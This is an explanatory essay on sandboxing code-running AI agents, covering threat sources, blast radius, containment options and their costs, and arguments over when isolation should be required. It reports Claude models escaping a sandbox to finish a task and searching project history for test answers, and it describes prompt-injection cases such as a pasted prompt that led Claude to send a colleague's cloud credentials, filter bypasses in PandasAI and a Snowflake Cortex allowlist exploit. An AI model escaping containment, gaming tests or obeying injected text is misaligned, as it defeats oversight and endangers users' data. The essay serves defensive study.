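# Sandboxing AI agents that run code: containment options and when a sandbox should be required

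## Agents that run code, and what "required" can mean

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes, networks and credentials the code inside it can reach. Engineers have long used sandboxes to run software they do not trust, and now also use them for code-running agents, which are AI models connected to tools that execute code or commands, with or without a person approving each step. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can edit files, run shell commands and install software on a developer's own computer or a server. The host is the machine or operating system on which the sandbox runs. A sandbox should achieve containment, which means that harm stays within the intended limits whatever the agent tries.

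People who build, buy and regulate these agents disagree about when a sandbox should be compulsory and when advice is enough. They disagree partly over evidence and partly because "required" has at least four senses in this field.

### A session without a sandbox

When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, the agent might use the command line of her laptop to read the repository (the project's folder of code, with its history), install a package that the test needs, and run the tests. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, coding agents run such tools with the same permissions as the user. The agent's commands can therefore open any file that the developer can.

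The first step, reading, requires a handful of source files, but the agent can reach far more. The project folder often holds a settings file with access tokens for outside services. The rest of the disk holds the code for the developer's other projects and the SSH keys she uses to log in to other machines. Reading also brings other people's text into the model's input, including pull requests, old commit messages and instruction files written for agents.

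To install the package, the agent needs a network connection and permission to write files. It downloads code written by strangers from a package server, and if the connection is unrestricted, its commands can also contact any other address and send it any data they can read. Permission to write is also risky because some files outside the project take effect later. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses by attacking systems, points to the command shell's start-up file. The shell executes this file automatically when it starts, so a change to it outlasts the session.

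Then the agent runs the tests, which executes the project's code, the package's code and whatever the agent has just written. The agent program's built-in checks can examine a command before it starts, but the agent program can't monitor or control any further program that the command launches. NVIDIA therefore recommends operating-system-level limits, which cover every process in the sandbox however it started.

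Some flaws expose users before they have consented to anything. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three in Claude Code, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the most direct case, Claude Code processed a repository's settings at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so an attacker who had prepared the repository could run code on the user's machine. Anthropic fixed this by postponing the processing until after the user answered. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, used the US National Vulnerability Database to confirm two flaws of this kind, one of which could leak the user's Anthropic API keys.

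OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes a default in which the agent has no network access and an operating-system sandbox limits what it can touch, typically to the current project. Under those limits, the keys cannot leave over the network. The agent also cannot install the package unless it is already on the machine or someone opens a connection to the package server. That connection is a permitted path, a channel that the sandbox leaves open on purpose. Most useful work needs at least one.

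### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks of agents by source. The first is user misuse, whether malicious or careless, such as telling the agent to get around an annoying check or to run a destructive command that the user does not understand. The second is model misbehaviour, in which the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic's engineers have seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. They expect weaker models to misread situations and make obvious mistakes, and stronger models to make fewer mistakes but be better at finding routes that no one thought to forbid. Harm can also come from actions that look harmless. In one result that Rashidi collected, agents took such actions outside the scope of the request at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting.

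The third source is outside attackers, who reach the agent through its tools, its files or the network. Some attack the surrounding software in conventional ways. Others use prompt injection, placing instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent follows them. This works because a language model receives the user's request and a file's contents as text in the same input, and nothing reliably separates instructions from data. In the session above, a few sentences in the repository's documentation might be enough. Vetting the tool that fetches the text does not remove the problem. Anthropic gives the example of a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub that passes every malware check and still delivers a file containing malicious instructions directly to the model.

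Injected text can also arrive through the user. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up work, but one step was to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. The colleague ran it, and when the team repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude completed the theft 24 times. Anthropic's engineers explain that their defences inside the model rely on the user's intent, and here the user had entered the instruction. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but the result is unfavourable to the company, which makes the account more credible.

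The case also shows how the three sources can combine, since an attacker acted through a careless user and a model that followed instructions. Limiting the environment does not require telling them apart, because no one can extract credentials from a sandbox that never held them, whatever the cause of the attempt. Rashidi similarly separates two research problems, prompt injection, which concerns what someone persuades a model to decide, and execution security, which concerns what happens when that decision reaches the operating system. A well-behaved model can still do damage if nothing restricts its actions, and an attacker who has taken over a model gains nothing if the system blocks the action. The organisers of the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 made the same distinction when they added a category for coding agents. They excluded tricks that only changed a model's output and accepted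 attacks that crossed a security boundary in ordinary use. Contestants demonstrated such attacks on Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

### Chance of failure and blast radius

Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage that failure could do. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. In the simplest model, the expected loss per session is *p* × *D*, where *p* is the chance of a harmful failure and *D* is the damage it causes. The blast radius is the upper limit on *D*. Better training and filters lower *p*, while a sandbox mostly reduces *D*.

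Even when *p* is small, a failure can become likely because agents run many sessions. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in a thousand goes wrong and that failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about 63% for a thousand sessions. Whether that is tolerable depends almost entirely on *D*. A failure is a nuisance if it can at worst spoil a copy of one project, but it is far more serious if the agent has write access to a company's live database.

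Anthropic's engineers report that progress in training and safeguards has made failure less likely, while the theoretical blast radius has grown as agents have gained more access. They write that a year earlier they would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that the blast radius of its model Claude Mythos Preview was too high for release.

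Reducing the blast radius makes an agent less useful. When Claude runs code inside the chat product claude.ai, the code runs on Anthropic's servers, in an environment that lasts for one session and has no access to the user's files. Little can go wrong there, but an agent confined this way could not have fixed the test on the developer's laptop. There are also intermediate settings, and Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent that only reads a database far more widely than one that writes to it.

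### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists met this trade-off decades before coding agents existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that the program does not pass the data to the program's owner. He called this the confinement problem, and observed that a leak generally leaves no evidence, whereas bad work shows up as wrong results. Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would be sufficient to prevent leaks. Lampson called this rule total isolation and judged it "quite impractical", since even innocuous-looking requests to the operating system can carry a signal. In one of his examples, the program leaks a little of the customer's data by encoding it in the bill for the service, because the owner has to receive a copy. Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate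 channel, and his remedy was to let the customer determine what it contains. The package server in the opening session is a channel of the same type.

Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The best known, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job needs. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, which is the same argument now made about blast radius. They also recommended fail-safe defaults, under which a system denies access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in such a system tends to block legitimate access, which people notice, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should be denied and may go unnoticed in normal use.

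*Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) used the word "sandboxing" more narrowly, for a way to keep faults in a distrusted extension from corrupting the larger program that loads it, such as a database. The method rewrote the extension's code, adding two instructions before each write or jump whose destination it could not verify in advance. These instructions forced the address into the extension's own region of memory. Programs ran about 4% slower on average. The basic method did not restrict reads. The same techniques could block those too, but would slow programs down more.

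Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, applied these ideas to AI. They were concerned with a future system of at least human-level intelligence that might falsify its tests, disable its monitors or break into other computers, and they used "containment" for the barriers that would prevent this. They argued that disconnecting the machine from the internet would not be enough, because that protects neither the integrity of the tests nor the monitoring. They found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years, so they proposed combining several dissimilar mechanisms so that one flaw would not defeat the whole container. They saw containment as a tool for testing systems while developers worked on better properties, not as a long-term answer to AI safety.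 They also worried that if a container was too awkward, researchers would disable something essential to get their work done. The same worry applies to a developer whose package will not install.

### Four senses of "required"

In the first sense, a sandbox is required when it is a technical default that the agent cannot switch off. The original version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, came close to this. The whole agent ran inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and according to Anthropic, no component outside had the authority to grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's control program out of the virtual machine because any start-up failure made the product unusable, but the code the agent executes still runs inside. In Claude Code, by contrast, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce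 it for each command. Anthropic concedes that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command without the sandbox.

In the second sense of "required", an organisation's policy makes the sandbox mandatory. OpenAI configures Codex for its own use so that only two modes are available, both inside the sandbox, and does not allow open-ended outbound connections. Its business customers can impose similar restrictions on their staff from a central page. Claude Code has managed settings for the same purpose, and they matter because its ordinary defaults are permissive. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the sandbox cannot start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, although an administrator can make the program exit instead. This default is contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe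 defaults. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* describes a second setting, which lets commands run outside the sandbox unless an administrator forbids it.

Standards bodies use the word in a third way. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, defined the terms for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. MUST and REQUIRED mean an absolute requirement of the specification. SHOULD and RECOMMENDED allow exceptions for valid reasons in particular circumstances, but anyone making an exception must first understand and weigh the full implications, so SHOULD is stronger than everyday advice. Leiba (2017), in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, added that only the capitalised words carry these meanings. Even a MUST binds only those who claim to follow the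 document. A company can likewise ignore NVIDIA's controls without breaking any rule, although NVIDIA calls some of them "mandatory", such as blocking network access to arbitrary sites, and others "recommended", such as giving the sandbox a separate operating-system kernel.

The fourth sense is a legal duty, which binds a company whether or not it has adopted a standard or written a policy. A court or regulator can impose consequences for a breach.

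A sandbox can be required in one sense and optional in another, so anyone who says one is required has to specify who requires it and who can lift the requirement. An individual who installs Claude Code can choose whether to turn on its sandbox, but a colleague whose employer enforces it through managed settings cannot. Early Cowork users had no choice about the virtual machine, even if neither their employer nor any law required one. A policy that exists only in the staff handbook is formally compulsory, but a developer can easily break it.

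### Nominal isolation and containment

A sandbox can be required in any of the four senses and still not work. Suppose the developer in the opening session turns on a sandbox that limits writes to the project folder but doesn't restrict reads or network access. A faulty test script can no longer wipe her other projects, but it can still read her SSH keys and send them anywhere. Against key theft, this is nominal isolation, meaning isolation that exists by name or configuration but that nobody has shown to contain the harm in question.

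Anthropic says effective sandboxing needs limits on both files and the network. If network access is open, an agent under an attacker's control can send out keys, and if file access is open, it can escape the sandbox and gain network access. According to Anthropic's documentation of October 2025, sandboxed commands in Claude Code could by default read the entire computer except certain denied directories, so only the network rule protected a key stored outside those directories. The sandbox restricts only shell commands, and the agent's other built-in tools run outside it.

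Containment is therefore always against a particular harm, and it is difficult to prove. Saltzer and Schroeder explained in 1975 that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so a designer can demonstrate it only by showing that they have anticipated every possible threat. They warned that concentrating on mechanisms that look logically impossible to defeat may create false confidence in the system as a whole.

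## The containment options: what each isolates and what it costs

Suppose the test script from the opening session unexpectedly reads an SSH key stored outside the project folder, connects to an outside address, and starts a second program. The script can do each of these only by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files, devices and processes. The containment options differ mainly in what handles the script's system calls and how much of the host's kernel the script can still reach. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) describes a spectrum from ordinary processes to designs that move more of the kernel's work into an isolated layer.

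### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox runs the program on the host but has the host's kernel block some of its system calls. macOS has a built-in mechanism called Seatbelt. On Linux, developers usually combine several tools. Landlock limits which folders a program can read or write and which network ports it can use, seccomp blocks system calls by type, and bubblewrap starts a program with its own restricted view of the file system and network. Any program started inside the sandbox inherits the restrictions, so the test script can launch its second program but gains no access by doing so. Whether the script can read the SSH key depends on the rules. Under Claude Code's defaults, it can read the key, but its connection fails.

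*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that combines Landlock and seccomp and needs no administrator rights. The kernel enforces every rule that can be set in advance, such as which folders are readable. A supervisor program outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on what the sandboxed program does as it runs, such as which address it tries to contact. The sandboxed program could submit an acceptable address for checking and then swap in another before the kernel acts on it. To prevent this, the supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy, and uses that copy to open the connection itself.

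Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and will not start on an older kernel, because it could apply only weaker rules there. But Claude Code, by default, keeps running without its sandbox if the sandbox can't start. In a ten-case test, Sandlock allowed and denied what its rules specified. The test shows that the rules work on ordinary requests, but it does not measure how well they withstand an attacker.

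A process sandbox contains a program only if the host's kernel has no exploitable bug in any part the program can still call and the supervisor is correct. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel bugs from the threats Sandlock addresses, along with side channels, which are leaks through by-products such as timing. They recommend a microVM where hostile customers might share a machine.

### Containers

A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and network but shares the host's kernel. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) lists the Linux features that container software combines. Namespaces give the group its own lists of processes, users and network connections, control groups limit its memory and processor time, and another mechanism gives it a private file tree. The SSH key is not in that tree unless someone mounts the folder that holds it, making the folder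 available inside the container. The connection usually succeeds because Docker, the most common container software, allows outgoing traffic by default. The second program appears only in the container's own process list, but its system calls go straight to the host's kernel.

Agache and colleagues at Amazon Web Services regard seccomp, which restricts system calls, as the most important security boundary in a container, but they explain that strict limits are hard to set. A trivial Linux program needs 15 system calls, while a typical 2015 Ubuntu installation needed 224 to run without problems. Blocking more calls breaks some software, but allowing more exposes more of the kernel. A coding agent might install almost anything, so its operator has to lean towards allowing more calls.

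The container runtime, the program that sets up containers, must also be correct. Rashidi cites a 2024 flaw in runc, a widely used runtime. The flaw left a reference to the host's file system open, so a specially prepared container could reach the host's files. The developers have since patched it.

A kernel crash also takes down every container that shares the kernel. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. In one security task, an agent crashed the kernel by running commands in its own container that it should have sent to a separate target machine. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, which puts a second boundary between them and the physical server.

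### Userspace kernels

A userspace kernel is a program that handles most system calls itself, so few reach the host's kernel. Google's gVisor works this way. According to gVisor, its Sentry is a kernel that intercepts and responds to the application's system calls, and its Gofer provides access to files. When the test script tries to read the SSH key, the Sentry passes the request to the Gofer, which can supply only files that belong to the container. The connection goes through network software inside the Sentry and leaves the machine unless a separate rule blocks it. The second program also runs on the Sentry.

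Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found in *The True Cost of Containing* that gVisor's Sentry offered applications 211 of Linux's 319 system calls while using only 55 of the host's. A seccomp filter blocked all other host calls, including those for opening files and creating network sockets, which gVisor's engineers had identified as common targets for attack. Someone who exploits a bug in the Sentry therefore controls a process with very little access, and needs another bug to get further.

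*Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) adds that most of gVisor's kernel interface is written in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. It also notes that sandboxes started from the same container image may share the underlying files, and that differences in how quickly those files load can reveal something about another sandbox's activity. A program that depends on a system call the Sentry lacks will fail or misbehave.

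### Virtual machines

A virtual machine (VM) runs its own kernel, which a hypervisor and processor features separate from the host. The test script can use every function of this guest kernel, and can even take it over without reaching the host. The developer's key is not on the VM's disk unless someone shares the folder that holds it. The connection goes through a simulated network card to the outside unless the host filters it. The second program runs on the guest kernel.

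Security then depends on the processor, the hypervisor, and the virtual machine monitor, the host program that simulates the disk and other devices. Agache and colleagues argue that this code is simpler and smaller than a full operating-system kernel, but its size varies. QEMU, a general-purpose monitor, has more than 1.4 million lines of code and can simulate over 40 devices. Amazon's engineers wrote Firecracker for microVMs, which are virtual machines with few devices, so that they start fast and expose little to attack. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines and simulates only a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. Both monitors also rely on KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, which adds 120,000 lines.

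Firecracker gives the guest a plain disk instead of a shared folder, because software for sharing a file system is large and would expose more of the host's kernel. A wrapper called the jailer confines the monitor with a private file tree and a filter that permits 24 system calls. An attacker who broke out of the guest into the monitor would still be in a process sandbox. Kata Containers, another system of this type, runs each container in a lightweight VM.

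Full virtual machines simulate more hardware than Firecracker does, so they can run more software. Firecracker could not start Microsoft Windows without significant changes, and DeepSeek uses QEMU for Android and tasks that need graphics. However, full virtual machines need a larger virtual machine monitor, which has more room for bugs.

Every kind of VM leaves side channels open to some degree because guests share a physical processor. Where customers share a server, Agache and colleagues recommend several countermeasures, such as turning off a processor feature that runs two tasks on one core and not sharing files between VMs. They say that no single layer can stop all of these attacks.

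### Language runtimes

A language runtime is the program that executes the code, such as the Java Virtual Machine or Google's JavaScript engine V8. It puts the boundary inside a single process and controls what the code can access. WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that many languages can compile to, comes from the same idea as the fault isolation of Wahbe and colleagues. Its runtime keeps each module in its own region of memory, and the module can read a file or open a connection only through functions that the surrounding program supplies. The test script gets the key only if one of those functions provides it, and the script normally cannot start another program.

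This boundary holds if the runtime's compiler and every supplied function are correct. Agache and colleagues note that running several customers' code in one process means trading functionality against resistance to side-channel attacks such as Spectre, which exploits processors' speculative execution. They rejected language runtimes for Amazon's Lambda service because its customers run arbitrary Linux programs. A coding agent may need to run such programs too, since a test suite may call a compiler, a package manager and a shell. A language runtime is better suited to an agent that only needs to do calculations or transform data.

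### A separate or disconnected machine

An agent can also work on a separate computer that holds only the files for its task. The SSH key isn't there unless someone copies it over, and the second program can damage only that machine. The boundary is the hardware and whatever controls the network between that machine and others. If the machine is online, the connection still goes out. Taking the machine offline blocks both the connection and the package installation, so someone has to supply a local copy of the packages.

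Many of the separate machines that run agents are shared servers. *Tide* (2026) describes cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which run each agent in its own microVM because one server hosts agents for many customers. Moving the work to the cloud protects the developer's laptop, but the provider must then protect its customers from one another. DeepSeek's platform also keeps the servers that train the model and the sandboxes that run the model's code on isolated networks, with a single service carrying all requests between them.

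The table below follows the three actions through the options.

| Option | What enforces the boundary, and so must be free of exploitable bugs | Read the SSH key | Connect to an outside address | Start a second program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Host's kernel and any supervisor | Depends on the file rules | Depends on the network rules | Works, under the same rules |
| Container | Host's kernel and the container runtime | Fails unless someone mounts the folder | Works unless a rule blocks it | Works, and calls the host's kernel directly |
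| Userspace kernel | Sentry, Gofer and the few host calls they use | Fails unless someone mounts the folder | Works unless a rule blocks it | Works, on the Sentry |
| MicroVM | Processor, hypervisor and a small monitor | Fails unless someone shares the folder | Works unless a rule blocks it | Works, on the guest kernel |
| Full VM | Processor, hypervisor and a large monitor | Fails unless someone shares the folder | Works unless a rule blocks it | Works, on the guest kernel |
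| Language runtime | The runtime and the functions supplied to the code | Fails unless a function gives access | Fails unless a function gives access | Normally impossible |
| Separate machine | Hardware and the network controls around it | Fails unless someone copies the key there | Works unless the machine is offline or a rule blocks it | Works, on that machine only |

Moving from a container to a full VM hardly changes whether the script can read the key or connect to the network. If someone shares the developer's home folder with a microVM and leaves the network open, the script can send out the key as easily as it could without a sandbox. The stronger kernel boundary makes it harder to break out of the microVM, but the script can read and send the key from inside it.

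### Choices that the kernel boundary does not settle

The operator still has to decide which files the agent gets, where it can connect, how it uses credentials, how much of the machine it can use and when the sandbox ends. These decisions are largely independent of the kernel boundary. For instance, Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, a programming interface for running agents on clusters of servers, lets the operator choose gVisor or Kata Containers for that boundary.

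**Files.** According to Anthropic, a user who shares a folder with Claude Cowork's VM can give the agent read-only access, full read and write access, or permission to read and write but not delete. Companies can also restrict which folders their staff may share. A link inside an approved folder can point to a file elsewhere, so the software must work out where the link leads before it checks whether the path is allowed.

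Sandlock also offers copy-on-write as an alternative, which saves the agent's changes in a separate layer and leaves the original files unchanged. When the command finishes, the developer or the program that started it can merge the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. This limits accidental damage to files but doesn't stop the agent from reading them.

**Egress.** Egress control limits which outside addresses or services the sandbox can contact, and is enforced outside the agent. It is usually an allowlist, a list of the only permitted destinations. DeepSeek sets one for each task, so an agent might be able to reach the Python package server but not the JavaScript one. A filter in the kernel rejects other traffic by address, port and protocol, and the platform can change the list between stages of the task.

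This type of filter cannot distinguish between two requests to the same service. Sandlock can also send web traffic through a proxy, an intermediary program that checks the type and exact path of each request. The proxy must decrypt encrypted traffic to inspect it, so programs in the sandbox must first trust a certificate that the operator installs. *Tracekit Box* (2026) lists known weaknesses of allowlists based on domain names, such as the fact that name lookups can themselves carry data. Programs can still misuse the paths that a correct allowlist permits.

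**Credentials.** A proxy outside the sandbox can let an agent use a service without holding the password or token for it. The agent's program sends a request without the secret. The proxy checks that the request is allowed, adds the secret, forwards the request and returns the service's reply. Code inside the sandbox can't steal the secret but can still misuse the access it gives, so the token should permit as little as possible. For example, if the token can delete a company's repositories, an injected prompt can make the agent delete them through the proxy.

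*Tracekit Box* describes a system that works this way and claims that, as far as its authors know, neither Anthropic's open-source sandbox software nor NVIDIA's OpenShell does so as shipped, though they are comparing competitors with their own product. Claude Cowork takes a related approach. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store, and the VM receives a token with reduced permissions for one session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own access.

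**Resource limits.** An agent can fill a disk or use up memory without breaking any file or network rules. Containers rely on control groups, which the kernel enforces. Firecracker can limit disk and network traffic in the monitor because its developers do not trust a guest to limit itself. Sandlock's supervisor counts the memory and processes that a program requests. The Sandlock paper considers this sufficient for careless code, but says that control groups are stronger against a program that tries to exhaust the kernel.

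Limits must also cover what the host stores for the sandbox. DeepSeek's platform records the output of each command, and one command with endless output used up tens of gigabytes of storage.

**Lifetime.** Deleting a sandbox after each task removes any malicious program left inside it and any secrets the agent copied there. It cannot retrieve data that has already left the sandbox, and it does not remove anything saved in a mounted folder or in the agent's long-term memory. Anthropic warns that injected instructions stored in such places load again every time the agent starts.

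Operators often keep a sandbox running for more than one command, because later commands depend on files and packages from earlier ones. In a sample from early 2026, half of DeepSeek's containers lasted more than 17.4 minutes, and 1% lasted over three hours. For short tasks, DeepSeek reuses containers and tries to clean them between tasks, but traces of one task could remain for the next. Amazon uses each Lambda microVM for only one customer function and replaces it within 12 hours.

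### Measured costs

The measurements below come from different machines and years, and most of the researchers tested their own systems. Young and colleagues, however, were university researchers who studied Google's software.

| Option | Measured cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | About 5 ms added to start a command | Wang and Zheng, 2026 |
| Container | 1.01 s to create and remove one; at least 3,200 on one server | Young and colleagues, 2019; Huang and colleagues, 2026 |
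| gVisor | 1.12 to 1.18 s to create and remove one; simple system calls at least 2.2 times slower than in a container | Young and colleagues, 2019 |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Under 125 ms to start; about 3 MB of extra memory; at least 800 on one server | Agache and colleagues, 2020; Huang and colleagues, 2026 |
| Full VM (QEMU) | About 131 MB of extra memory | Agache and colleagues, 2020 |

Huang and colleagues, who run both microVMs and containers in production, report that microVMs start more slowly and use more memory. The table's start times for the two aren't directly comparable because they come from different test setups. Young and colleagues timed creation and removal through Docker, and gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes most of the start time in its own tests to Docker. Agache and colleagues used a minimal kernel for their microVMs, and found that Ubuntu's standard kernel took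 another 900 ms.

Start time matters most when an agent gets a new sandbox for every command. In Wang and Zheng's test, a trivial command took 6 ms with Sandlock and about 44 times as long in a Docker container, or roughly a quarter of a second. Forty such commands, each in a new container, would take about ten seconds. If the agent keeps one container for the whole session, the startup delay occurs only once. Operators can also start sandboxes in advance. To find how many they need in reserve, they multiply the number used per second by the seconds each takes to start. At eight new microVMs per second and 125 ms each, Amazon needs a reserve of one.

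Memory limits how many sandboxes fit on a server. For a thousand small VMs, Firecracker's overhead would come to about 3 GB and QEMU's to about 131 GB. Containers remain attractive despite Firecracker's low overhead. In 2026, DeepSeek's servers ran four times as many containers as microVMs. About 90% of both used no more than 5% of the processor time they had requested, because they were mostly idle while the model generated its next action. DeepSeek cut the microVMs' peak memory use by 40.2% by keeping one shared copy of common files on the host. Amazon's engineers advise against sharing files in a public cloud because of timing attacks, so this technique may be unavailable to a provider with many customers.

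With gVisor, the slowdown depends almost entirely on what the program does. Calculations run at full speed because the processor executes the program's instructions directly. Programs that make many system calls slow down most. Young and colleagues found that opening and closing a file on the host took 518 microseconds, 216 times as long as in an ordinary container. At that rate, a test run that opens 10,000 files would lose about five seconds. Loading Python modules usually took two to four times as long, but keeping the files in gVisor's own memory removed much of this slowdown. Engineers at the Chinese technology company Ant explain in *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant* (gVisor, 2021) that they can reduce the overhead of intercepting system calls but not remove it.

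These gVisor figures are old, and the gVisor project now recommends a faster interception method that Young and colleagues did not test. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new connection and slowed sequential file reads by about 20 to 40%. The paper treats this overhead as unimportant because each call to the AI model takes 500 to 3,000 ms. That reasoning is convincing for agents that mostly wait for a model, but less so for one that compiles a large project.

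In 2020, a Firecracker guest managed about 13,000 small disk reads per second on hardware capable of over 340,000, though Amazon's engineers expected this speed to improve. In 2026, Wang and Zheng found that Sandlock ran the database Redis as fast as an unprotected system, to within the variation between runs, while Docker reached about 76% of that speed.

Isolation can also make ordinary work harder. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on macOS, using 23 tests of what a user could do inside them. Docker Sandboxes and the paper's own SideKernel sandbox each passed 19, and the other three each passed 12. SideKernel's developers chose the tests, which may have favored it, but even the two best sandboxes failed four.

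### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic has used three of these options for three groups of users. Each claude.ai session runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, mainly to protect Anthropic's systems and isolate customers from one another. Because gVisor and seccomp had already withstood years of attacks, Anthropic's engineers focused their security review on the newer software they had built around gVisor. They report that across all three products, the standard isolation components held and the flaws appeared in their own additions.

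Claude Code needs the developer's files and tools, so it runs on the developer's machine. At launch it had no sandbox and asked the user to approve each write, command or network connection. Anthropic later added a process sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands inside the sandbox can run without approval, and approval prompts fell by 84%. The sandbox starts quickly and works with the developer's existing tools, but the user still has to judge any request to go beyond it. Anthropic considers this reasonable for people who can read shell commands.

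Anthropic did not make the same assumption about the office workers who use Claude Cowork. A user who cannot interpret a command can't sensibly approve an exception for it, so Anthropic chose a boundary that is always on. Cowork used a full VM, built on Apple's virtualisation software on macOS and Microsoft's on Windows. The VM has its own Linux kernel, and the only host files visible inside it are the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder. Of the six main isolation mechanisms Anthropic counts in this design, two operate outside the guest kernel and would keep working if the agent gained full control of the VM. The other four depend on the guest.

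Cowork's agent loop is the program that sends requests to the model and carries out the actions in its responses. Anthropic moved the loop out of the VM because of start-up failures, which had also left Claude unable to help the user find the fault. Anthropic describes the effect on security as minimal because the VM still controls the files and network that the executed code can reach. That is true of code in the VM, but the loop now processes the model's output on the host, so a bug in the loop could affect the host directly.

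The cloud platforms in *Tide*, by contrast, keep the loop inside each agent's microVM. DeepSeek now runs it in a sandbox too, with a separate container to manage that sandbox, mainly so that long tasks survive when the company interrupts a training job.

Anthropic also moved local connectors out of Cowork's VM. These are programs on the user's computer that give the agent access to other tools, such as a database. Inside the VM they were harder to audit, they broke when Anthropic updated the VM, and some could not reach the host programs they needed. They now have the same access as the user's other software, so the VM no longer limits everything the agent can do. Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which connectors to allow.

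Corporate security teams also reported that they could not monitor activity inside Cowork's VM. Many companies install software that watches each computer for signs of an attack, but this software showed the VM as a single process, with no record of the files and commands inside it. Administrators can collect event logs from the VM afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. The problem is greatest for companies whose compliance rules require them to monitor every machine.

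## Three views on when a sandbox should be required

Anthropic gave developers a sandbox they can sometimes bypass, and office workers a virtual machine that is always on. Security specialists will judge that difference according to what they think a sandbox is for. On the baseline view, every agent that runs code needs isolation, so a developer's skill is no reason to weaken it. On the proportionate view, isolation should fit the risk and the user, so Anthropic was right to treat the two groups differently. On the insufficiency view, both products leave the main danger in place, because it comes either from the accounts users connect to their agents or from models that can break out of standard isolation.

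Few people hold any of these views in pure form. The companies and researchers who argue for them mostly address engineers, so "required" usually means that a competent engineer should use a sandbox, not that the law should mandate one.

### The baseline view: isolate every agent that runs code

NVIDIA's AI Red Team has argued for this view in three articles. In the team's terms, the argument runs as follows.

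1. An agent writes or chooses code on the basis of text, and an attacker may have supplied some of that text.
2. Developers must therefore treat the code as untrusted, whoever asked for it.
3. Neither filters on the code nor checks inside the agent program can reliably stop a harmful command, because they cannot predict everything the command will do or control the programs it starts.
4. Limits at operating-system level cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.
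5. These limits usually cost little compared with running the model, and the security benefit outweighs the inconvenience.

The resulting rule is that an agent may run code only inside enforced isolation. An organisation can adjust the details but should not omit the isolation.

The main example in NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* is PandasAI, a software library that lets people ask questions about their data in plain language. A model turns each question into Python code, and the application runs it. The library's developers had added a filter to remove dangerous operations. NVIDIA's team bypassed it by using functions in other libraries that the permitted libraries had loaded internally, and could then run any command on the machine.

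The repeated repairs support the premise about filters. An outside researcher publicly reported a problem in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more in June 2024, the developers released fixes in July, and in November NVIDIA sent them more ways to bypass the filter. The developers also added an extension that runs the code in a container and a check by a language model, which NVIDIA thinks is open to the same kind of bypass. NVIDIA concludes that "execution isolation is mandatory" for AI-driven code execution.

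Lists of approved commands have a similar weakness. According to NVIDIA, attackers often reach a restricted tool through an approved one. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI and security, discusses a flaw that the security company PromptArmor found in Snowflake's Cortex agent. The agent treated a command for displaying files as safe to run without approval. Text injected into a repository exploited a shell feature to make that command download and run an attacker's program. Snowflake has since fixed the flaw. Willison does not trust such lists at all and prefers to assume that a command could do anything its process has permission to do.

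Using a second AI model to review each command has a different weakness. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, based on six months of attacks on various agents, explains that ordinary development requires running tests and installing packages. A reviewing model is therefore likely to allow both. But if an attacker wrote the test or the package, allowing it effectively lets the attacker run any code.

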